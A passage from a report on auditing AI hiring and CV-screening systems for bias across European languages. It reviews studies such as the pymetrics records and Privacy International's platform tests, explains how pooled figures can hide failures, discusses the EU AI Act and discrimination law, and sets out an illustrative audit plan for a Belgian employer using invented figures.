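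Spanish and German results were again close, with stability scores differing by less than 0.02 for ten of the twelve teams. This makes it reasonable to expect similar problems in Italian or Polish, which also have grammatical gender, but neither competition tested either language.

Grammar can partly replace names as a signal of gender. *Beyond Names* (Benedetto, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) found that in educational recommendations, grammatical gender alone produced up to 76% of the bias seen with names. Removing the name from a French or Spanish CV may therefore leave much of the gender signal in place, while in English it removes one of the main clues.

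### Which applicants the benchmark represents

Malt's researchers do not present their benchmark as a full audit or as a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act. The benchmark contains no names, so researchers cannot use it to repeat Wilson and Caliskan's test of race and gender in other languages. It also does not measure how Turkish or Moroccan applicants would rank.

All the profiles are for white-collar technology work, where skills such as HTML have the same name in most languages. Profiles for cleaners or nurses might contain fewer shared terms, so gendered words could affect the match more. People also use feminine titles more in some jobs than in others. *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution* found feminine titles in Polish texts, and gender-inclusive titles in Swiss German job advertisements, more often for middle-class than for working-class occupations. A woman who uses a masculine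 title for herself would not face the penalty that the twins measure, but her name might still affect her ranking.

Neither the Malt benchmark nor García-Sardiña and colleagues' job titles contain gender-inclusive forms such as the German *Student:in*. Research on English is unlikely to fill this gap. Schmidt and Hess (2026) argue that methods for assessing gender-neutral language in English do not work in German, because gender is part of German word forms.

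The synthetic text is more uniform than real profiles, with a vocabulary of about 22,000 words, compared with 33,000 in a same-sized sample from Malt's platform. It is still realistic enough to be useful for training. A model trained on synthetic data and tested on real cases achieved 80% of the improvement in ranking quality that real data provided. This finding supports the benchmark's accuracy results more than its fairness results, because the experiment did not test whether real men and women write in the same way as the twins.

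One researcher checked all the twins. The known errors included changes to technical terms, formatting and the gender of other people mentioned in a profile. The researchers describe these errors as rare, but a second reviewer could have shown how many the first missed. Errors matter more in French, Spanish and German, where the model had to rewrite more text.

A vendor may also adapt an embedding model before selling it. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) found that, in six models from the E5 and LaBSE families, further training a model to imitate another significantly increased bias in a test on biographies. Training for yes-or-no classification had no significant effect. An employer whose software uses an adapted version of E5 therefore needs bias test results for that version, in the languages its applicants use.

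## Evidence from hiring systems in use

Records from hiring systems in use show what happened to real applicants. These applicants differ in many ways at once, so the cause of a gap between groups is harder to identify than in audits that test how a model responds when one detail of an invented applicant's CV changes. In one set of records, a vendor's assessments passed the four-fifths test overall but failed it for dozens of individual jobs. An audit result for one job may therefore not hold for another, even when the same vendor's software screens applicants for both.

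### Four million applications at one vendor

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Between December 2018 and December 2022, all the applications went through pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The researchers could not observe the final decisions, but they believe employers very likely rejected the other applicants.

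Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Pymetrics researchers had earlier published similar pooled results and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting it as failing if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

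| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the White rate, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Positions that failed | 47 of 883 | 82 of 772 |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Shortfall in recommendations | 29,320 | 11,513 |

The shortfall is the number of extra applications the models would have recommended if they had recommended the group as often as the most successful group at each failing position. For Asian applicants, it was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, an average gap of about 25 percentage points at those positions. Name-swap audits of recent language models typically find gaps of three points or less, but they compare applicants who are identical except for their names, while the pymetrics records cover everyone who applied. The researchers had no independent measure of how well the applicants would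 have done the job, so they could not tell how much of the shortfall was unjustified.

The true number of affected applications may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. But the test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, and a small group can do best by chance.

The failures are more surprising because pymetrics tries to remove such differences from each model before a client uses it. External researchers had confirmed this for seven models in a study funded by pymetrics. The failures may have occurred because later applicants differed from the people whose data the company used for its checks. If so, the result of those checks did not transfer to the actual applicants, even though the vendor and method stayed the same.

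The study provides little evidence about Europe specifically. A quarter of the employers had accounts in the region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and London was the most common city in the data. But more than half of the applicants had no recorded country, and the researchers did not break down the race results by country. They also used American race categories, which had no separate group for Turkish or Moroccan applicants. "Asian" could include both a graduate in Mumbai and a British applicant of Indian descent, though only the British applicant belongs to a local minority. The shortfall of 29,320 therefore does not measure how the models treated Asian minorities in European countries.

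The records also show that 10% of people who applied to four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if each decision were independent, probably because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so models at different employers score the same data. In Kline and colleagues' field experiment on American employers, by contrast, the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. A bias audit at one employer would not detect repeated rejection across employers.

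### How a pooled result can hide failures

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The invented figures below show how these two patterns can cancel out in the overall results.

| Position | Majority recommended | Minority recommended | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
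|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 1.10 | passes |
| Finance | 200 of 400 (50%) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.70 | fails |
| Both pooled | 400 of 800 (50%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.90 | passes |

Biases in different languages can cancel out in the same way if a model slightly favours a minority in Dutch and penalises it in French. Pooling languages can also hide a penalty that exists in every one of them. This can happen if a model is more lenient with English CVs than with Dutch ones and most minority applicants write in English.

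| Language of the CV | Majority recommended | Minority recommended | Ratio | Four-fifths test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 150 (60%) | 0.75 | fails |
| Dutch | 360 of 900 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.75 | fails |
| Both pooled | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 105 of 200 (52.5%) | 1.19 | passes |

The model fails in both languages, yet it appears to favour the minority in the pooled figures. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, requires only that acceptance rates differ between languages and that the groups use the languages in different proportions. The first condition is realistic, since GPT-3.5 was much more lenient in Dutch than in English in Huijzer and Chen's experiment. A vendor that reports one figure for all of Europe could therefore pass an audit even if its system fails in every country.

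Reporting results by country could still hide failures in individual positions. When Bommasani and colleagues grouped the positions by broad occupation, only architecture and engineering still showed a failure. In computing and mathematical jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions failed. The researchers recommend measuring each position separately and point out that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to merge data across positions and employers.

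However, separate results need enough applicants. The difference in the finance row above is statistically significant, but the same rates would not be if only a fifth as many people had applied (7 of 20 and 40 of 80). Many European employers will have fewer than 20 Moroccan applicants for a vacancy. An auditor can combine small samples more safely by calculating the gap within each position and language, then averaging the gaps. This prevents the reversal in the second table because it compares applicants only with others in the same position and language. Opposite gaps could still cancel out, so the auditor also needs to report how much the gaps vary.

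### Identical CVs with different scores

The campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, for *Humanless Resources*, published in July 2026. It found that each platform gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection.

Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) sets out the method. The group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each submitted the same CV to all ten listings for one of the jobs, then ten times to a single listing. On Talenteria, they also set rules that rejected applicants scoring below 6 out of 10, sent those scoring 6 to 9 to interview and marked those scoring higher for an offer.

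The test involved only two people's careers and did not compare demographic groups, so it is evidence of inconsistency rather than discrimination. But inconsistency makes any bias audit of such a system harder to interpret. If an auditor changes the name on one CV and the score falls from 6.5 to 5.5, the name change may not have caused the drop.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much data an auditor might need. Suppose repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 1 point out of 10, and the model scores CVs with Turkish names 0.2 points lower on average.

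1. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points, which is seven times the real gap.
2. With 100 pairs of scores, the standard error of the average difference is 1.4 / √100 = 0.14 points. The 95% margin is about 0.28 points either way, so the audit would probably miss the gap.
3. With about 400 pairs, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting it.

Noise also makes results seem to transfer less well than they do. Suppose an auditor runs the same English audit twice, and the groups' average scores correlate at only 0.5 between the runs. Suppose the same is true in German. Even if the model's underlying treatment of the groups is the same in both languages, the expected correlation between one English run and one German run is √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.5. An auditor who did not repeat the test within each language might attribute the disagreement to language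 when it is entirely due to chance.

A system with noisy scores can still pass a bias audit. If it picked its shortlist at random, every group would have the same chance, and the system would pass given enough applicants. An audit of group differences therefore needs a separate check that the scores are repeatable.

Privacy International also found that both platforms gave higher scores to CVs that ChatGPT wrote from the job description than to the staff members' own CVs, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) denied intentionally favouring AI-written CVs but acknowledged that a CV closely tailored to the job description may seem a better match because it shares more terms with it. This could affect audits that use synthetic CVs. If a model scores them higher than real ones, more applicants will pass the cut-off,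 which makes the ratio look better.

Talenteria accepted that its scores may vary somewhat, and said that since the tests in January and February it had replaced OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models with the GPT-5 family. It releases a new version of its product about once a month, and some customers can choose which OpenAI model to use. Two employers with the same software may therefore be running different models, and a favourable audit at one may not apply to the other, even if both screen in the same language.

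### Danish recruiters and an algorithm's shortlist

Recruiters can correct a model's bias or add to it. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, studied this at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Since 2023, an algorithm has suggested 100 candidates for each vacancy from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can check the suggestions or skip them and run their own search. They do not see candidates' names, photographs or gender.

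The researchers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted. To represent the algorithm alone, they took its top suggestions for each job, using the same number of candidates as recruiters had actually contacted.

| Candidates | Number of jobs | Ratio (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's top suggestions, all jobs | 58,765 | 0.70 |
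| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Algorithm's top suggestions, jobs where recruiters checked them | 37,070 | 0.71 |
| Contacted in those jobs, from the suggestions | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| Contacted in those jobs, from the recruiter's own search | 37,070 | 0.88 |
| Contacted in those jobs, total | 37,070 | 0.85 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the algorithm together produced the fairest lists. The comparison between 0.85 and 0.81 only weakly supports this. Recruiters decided when to check the algorithm's suggestions, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed from the start. The evidence that recruiters corrected the algorithm is stronger, because the ratios of 0.71 and 0.85 come from the same jobs.

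The Danish algorithm would have failed the four-fifths test if audited alone, but the whole process passed. Recruiters at Jobindex therefore reduced the disadvantage, whereas the Flemish estimate was based on the assumption that employers would add to it. The Danish result concerns gender, with names hidden, so it does not show that recruiters would also correct a penalty for Turkish applicants whose names they could see.

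Unlike the ratios in a name-swap audit, the Danish ratios also do not compare equally qualified men and women. If Jobindex had many vacancies for electricians, most of whom are men, recruiters would contact more men even if they treated every electrician equally. Comparing men and women within job categories reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, since people in the same category can have different skills.

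| Job category | Share of CVs from the larger group | Ratio (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |
| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Executive management and boards | 75% men | 1.39 |

Women were contacted more often than men in only 13 of the 87 categories. Most recent chat models that show a gender gap in English tests favour women, so an employer who relied on those tests would have expected the opposite result at Jobindex. But the Danish algorithm is a different type of model, which Jobindex trained on candidates' responses to recruiters. Kaya and Bogers suggest that it may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. They also describe their findings as specific to Denmark's culture and labour market.

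### What Swiss recruiters did with search results

Hangartner, Kopp and Siegenthaler used platform records to come closer to a controlled comparison. They studied Job-Room, the recruitment website of the Swiss public employment service, where recruiters search for candidates, open profiles and click a button to see contact details. For each search, the researchers knew which candidates the site displayed, how long the recruiter spent on each profile and whom they contacted. They could therefore compare candidates in the same search whose recorded characteristics differed only in origin.

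LSE's *Big data from online recruitment platforms show discrimination* (2021) describes data on 452,729 searches by 43,352 recruiters. The data were collected from March to December 2017, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*. On average, recruiters were 6.5% less likely to contact immigrants than otherwise identical Swiss candidates. Kaya and Bogers report a range of 4% to 19% across immigrant and minority groups. The gap was especially large for people from the Balkans, Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

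These are relative differences, so a penalty of 19% means a ratio of 0.81, and even the worst-treated group would narrowly pass the four-fifths test. Minority applicants in the GEMM experiment did much worse in Norway and the UK. However, GEMM measured replies to applications, whereas the Swiss study measured clicks on candidates whom recruiters had found themselves, so the gap does not necessarily mean that Swiss recruiters are fairer.

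The penalty was up to 20% larger just before lunch and at the end of the working day, when recruiters spent less time on each profile. Recruiters at Jobindex contacted a more balanced group of candidates than they viewed, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny. Both results suggest that human review is a weaker safeguard when recruiters are in a hurry.

Gender made no difference on average in Switzerland, but this average, too, combined opposite patterns. Recruiters were 7% less likely to contact women than men in the five occupations with the fewest women, and 13% more likely in the five with the most. The Danish gap for electricians was far larger than the Swiss gap in male-dominated jobs, but only the Swiss researchers compared candidates with the same recorded qualifications. The difference between the two countries may therefore be due as much to the research methods as to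 how recruiters behaved.

In their summary, Hangartner and colleagues report results for Switzerland as a whole. Data like theirs could help separate the effects of language and country. Comparing searches in German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland would hold the platform and national labour law constant, although the regions also differ in their employers and immigrant populations. The result would apply to recruiters rather than a screening model, because the study measured how people chose among the candidates the site displayed.

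### Rerunning real applications

Auditors can run controlled tests on real applicants' data. Bommasani and colleagues selected 1,000 real applicants at random and had pymetrics run their game results through models for jobs they had never applied to. They obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 models. Each person's data stayed the same across models, so any difference in that person's results came from the models.

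A vendor could use the same approach to test transfer between languages. It would take real Dutch CVs that a client had received, translate them into German and French, and score every version on the live system with the client's usual settings. Changing the names in each language would show whether the score gap between groups differed from one language to another. The vendor would need to score each version several times to measure noise, and have native speakers check that the translations read like real CVs.

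Independent researchers cannot run such a test without the vendor's cooperation. The pymetrics data came from a voluntary agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and suggest that legislators consider requiring access. Researchers can also lack information about applicants. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021 to keep recruiters from using it, so the researchers had to infer it from first names for many candidates. First names worked well for inferring gender, but they show much less reliably whether someone's family came from Turkey or Morocco.

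## What European law asks an audit to cover

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require a hiring system's data to suit the setting where the system will operate. European law does not expressly require a vendor to test the system in every language its applicants use, but a vendor with only English tests would struggle to show that it has suitable data for Dutch or French applicants. EU discrimination law already applies to employers, whatever software they use.

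### Hiring systems in the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Point 4(a) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers systems for recruitment or selection, in particular those intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Legislators classed these systems as high-risk because they can appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights as workers (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 57*).

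A ranking tool stays in this category even if a human reviews its output. The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a tool that scores CVs and suggests a top five. It counts as high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because they rely mainly on its ranking. Software that only organises the contents of CVs in a searchable database is exempt, and a tool that helps applicants tailor their own CVs falls outside point 4(a).

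If a system rewrites every CV in standard English and then ranks the candidates, its vendor has only a weak argument that the rewriting software is also exempt, because anything lost in the rewriting can change the ranking. The examples appear to come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), so the final version may differ.

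### When the duties start

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for duties on Annex III systems, which include hiring systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), members approved an amended version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The regulation took effect on 27 July. Some press coverage in August still gave the old date for hiring systems, probably because it is still the Act's general start date.

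If a vendor lawfully sells a system in the EU before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. The date of the first sale also applies to all later copies of the same type and model, so an employer could buy an unchanged system in 2029 that has never had to meet these rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

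Products built on language models may lose this exemption quickly. Talenteria, for example, replaced one generation of OpenAI models with another within months. A recital in the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes changing the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Replacing the model or extending an English product to Dutch could qualify, depending on what the vendor had planned and documented from the start.

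### Does Article 10 require a test in each language?

The European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Providers must examine these datasets for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Paragraph 4 adds that datasets must reflect the particular features of the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where the system will be used, but only "to the extent required by the intended purpose".

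The word "language" does not appear in the article. A vendor that wanted to test only in English could cite this omission and the qualification in paragraph 4. It could add that the article regulates datasets, not the scores a name-swap audit measures. If its software translates every CV into English before ranking it, the vendor could also argue that the ranking model processes only English text.

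These arguments are not very convincing for a product sold to screen Dutch CVs, because reading Dutch is part of its intended purpose and English CVs with American names do not represent the people it will assess. Translation is also part of the system and can introduce its own errors. Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures appropriate to their purpose. The more natural reading is therefore that the vendor needs some evidence from each language it advertises, though not necessarily a full audit in each.

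Local testing also has a legal advantage. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting of use is presumed to comply with paragraph 4. A vendor with only English data would have to prove compliance some other way. But the presumption depends on the training data as well as the test data, and a vendor that builds on another company's language model may not know what that model was trained on. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs.

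Vendors would benefit from the narrow reading and applicants from the broad one, but no court has had to choose between them in a case against a hiring vendor, because the duty does not apply yet. The Commission's draft guidance does not settle the question either. It covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on compliance is to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*).

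Technical standards could provide an answer, since a system that meets the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the legal duties those standards cover. But only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Outside bodies do not routinely check hiring systems before sale either. Among the uses in Annex III, they currently assess only biometric systems, so hiring vendors decide for themselves whether English tests are enough.

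### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU directives prohibit discrimination in hiring based on racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these traits. If a model gave the same CV a lower score under a Moroccan name than under a Flemish one, that would most likely be direct discrimination, and an employer could defend it only under narrow exceptions. Name-swap audits are well suited to detecting this kind of difference in scores.

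Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A single cut-off score for all CVs could be such a rule if the model gives lower scores to CVs written in English, as in the earlier example of a Dutch employer. That employer could probably justify requiring good Dutch for a job answering customers' calls, but would find it harder to justify a difference in scores unrelated to the job.

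To find indirect discrimination, an auditor needs to vary such neutral features or compare what happens to real applicants. EU law has no fixed threshold like the American four-fifths rule for judging the result. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a British case about unfair dismissal, the EU's Court of Justice considered a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met, a ratio of 0.89. The court thought these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A vendor therefore cannot treat a ratio of 0.85 as safe in Europe just because it is above 0.80.

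### Ethnicity data and the French example

Comparing real applicants by origin requires data that European employers often lack. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing information that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity and discrimination may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race.

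French researchers can use a person's nationality and place of birth, and those of the person's parents. These data identify many children of Moroccan immigrants but miss the grandchildren, who may have the same surnames. They also give an auditor no direct way to count Black applicants whose families have been French for generations.

Article 4a, added to the AI Act by amendment, lets providers of high-risk systems and employers that use them process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. They must also keep it from other parties, which could make it difficult to bring in an outside auditor. The provision doesn't require employers to collect sensitive data, so it doesn't help a French vendor whose clients have never recorded their applicants'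 origins.

A name-swap test avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor invents the applicants and chooses their names, so nobody has to reveal their origin. Article 4a gives vendors a reason to begin with such a test, because it requires them to consider synthetic data first.

This test solves only part of the problem, however. It measures how a model responds to a Moroccan name, not what share of applicants of Moroccan origin reach the shortlist, so it misses most indirect discrimination. If the auditor puts invented names on real people's CVs, the rest of each CV may still be personal data. An auditor who uses names to guess the origins of real applicants is again processing sensitive information.

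### New York's categories

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, relies on the kind of data that French employers lack. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit in the legal sense.

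The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. Its racial categories come from a federal reporting form: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. On that form, "White" includes people with origins in the Middle East or North Africa as well as Europe. The invented figures below show how this classification would affect a Belgian audit.

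| Applicants' origin | Selected | Rate | Ratio with separate groups | Ratio in New York's categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 (White, 38.2%) |
| Moroccan or Turkish | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 (White, 38.2%) |
| Congolese | 36 of 100 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.94 (Black) |

The system selects Moroccan and Turkish applicants half as often as Belgian ones, but the New York report would not show this because it counts all three groups as White. The low Moroccan and Turkish rate also pulls down the White average, which makes the result for Congolese applicants look better. Polish and Romanian applicants would also be counted as White. A "Hispanic or Latino" result would mean little in Belgium and would be hard to interpret in Spain, where most people are of Spanish origin.

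The New York audit does not cover religion, age or disability, although European employers may not discriminate on any of these grounds and field experiments have found that they carry some of the largest penalties. It also uses the median score as its cut-off, which is lenient for an employer that invites one applicant in ten. In the Flemish audit of GPT-3.5, the impact ratio got worse as the cut-off rose. New York's method of combining race and sex is worth copying, however, because the penalty for Turkish names in the Flemish audit fell mainly on women.

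### An American audit file in Belgium

Suppose an American vendor sells software that uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 100. The vendor's audit file contains a New York report on American applicants and a name-swap test with Black and White names on English CVs. The file also documents how consistent the scores are and how well they separate strong CVs from weak ones. The vendor now wants to sell the software to a Belgian employer that receives applications in Dutch, French and German.

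The AI Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are established, so it covers the American vendor too (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the vendor makes its first European sale after 2 December 2027, all the high-risk duties apply.

| Part of the audit file | Use in Belgium | What the vendor needs to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and cut-off | Reusable if Belgian clients get the same ones | A check of each client's settings |
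| Test software and statistical plan | Reusable | A new sample-size calculation for each language |
| English CVs and vacancies | Source texts for translation | Checks by native speakers, with Belgian schools and employers added |
| Consistency and accuracy results | Method only | Both tests in each language |
| Gender result | A prediction of the direction | Names and word forms in each language |
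| Black-White name result | Of little use | Name tests with Belgian minorities |
| New York impact ratios | None | Outcomes for Belgian applicants, by job and language |

The vendor should begin by scoring the same CVs in all four languages, with the names unchanged. This shows whether a score of 70 means the same in German as in English, and whether the model still prefers the stronger CVs. If the model does not prefer the stronger CVs, finding no gap between names would mean little. The vendor also has to score each CV several times, because the random variation in scores may differ between languages.

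The vendor should then run the name test with Moroccan, Turkish, Congolese and Eastern European names, as well as names typical of Flemish and French-speaking Belgians. Few Belgians in the Flemish survey could identify Congolese names, so the vendor should check whether the model can. It should also put Flemish names on French CVs and French-speaking Belgians' names on Dutch ones, because language is a protected ground under Belgium's anti-discrimination act of 2007 and a model might score a CV lower when the name is unusual in its language.

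Running the same Belgian names on the English CVs would allow the new tests to be compared with the old file. If Moroccan names lower the score by three points in both Dutch and English, the penalty probably does not depend on the language. If they lower it by three points in Dutch but not at all in English, the vendor cannot use its English tests in place of the Dutch ones.

A gender bias test needs a different design in each language. On French and German CVs, the vendor has to change job titles and word endings along with the name, then change each separately to find out which affects the result. Dutch word forms may carry too little information about gender for a test without names. The American gender result is a reasonable starting prediction for this product only because it uses a chat model rather than an embedding model.

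Some Belgian applications will also combine languages, such as a French CV for a vacancy advertised in Dutch. The vendor should test these combinations, because TalentCLEF's rankings were least stable when the vacancy and the CVs were in different languages. The vendor should also vary the other signals of origin in real CVs, including the photograph if the software processes page images.

All this takes a large but manageable number of scores. With four minorities, two genders and 400 pairs for each comparison, as in the earlier example of noisy scores, one language requires 3,200 pairs, or 6,400 scores. Dutch, French, German and English together require 25,600 scores. Finding people who can make the translated CVs read like real Belgian ones is harder than collecting the scores.

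The vendor might save some of that work by reusing an audit from the Netherlands, France or Germany. Reuse is most tempting for German, because Belgium's German-speaking community has only around 80,000 people. A test from Germany could show whether the same model processes German CVs properly and how feminine job titles affect its output. The vendor would still need to rerun a smaller version with Belgian vacancies and names, since Article 10 refers to the geographical setting and not just to the text the model processes.

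Once the system is in use, the employer should compare outcomes within each job and language, because opposite gaps could cancel out in a single figure for Belgium. German-language applications may never include enough people from each minority for this comparison, so the audit would have to rely more on the repeated name tests there. Each time the vendor replaces the underlying model, it can reuse the translations, name lists and test software, but it has to produce new scores in every language.
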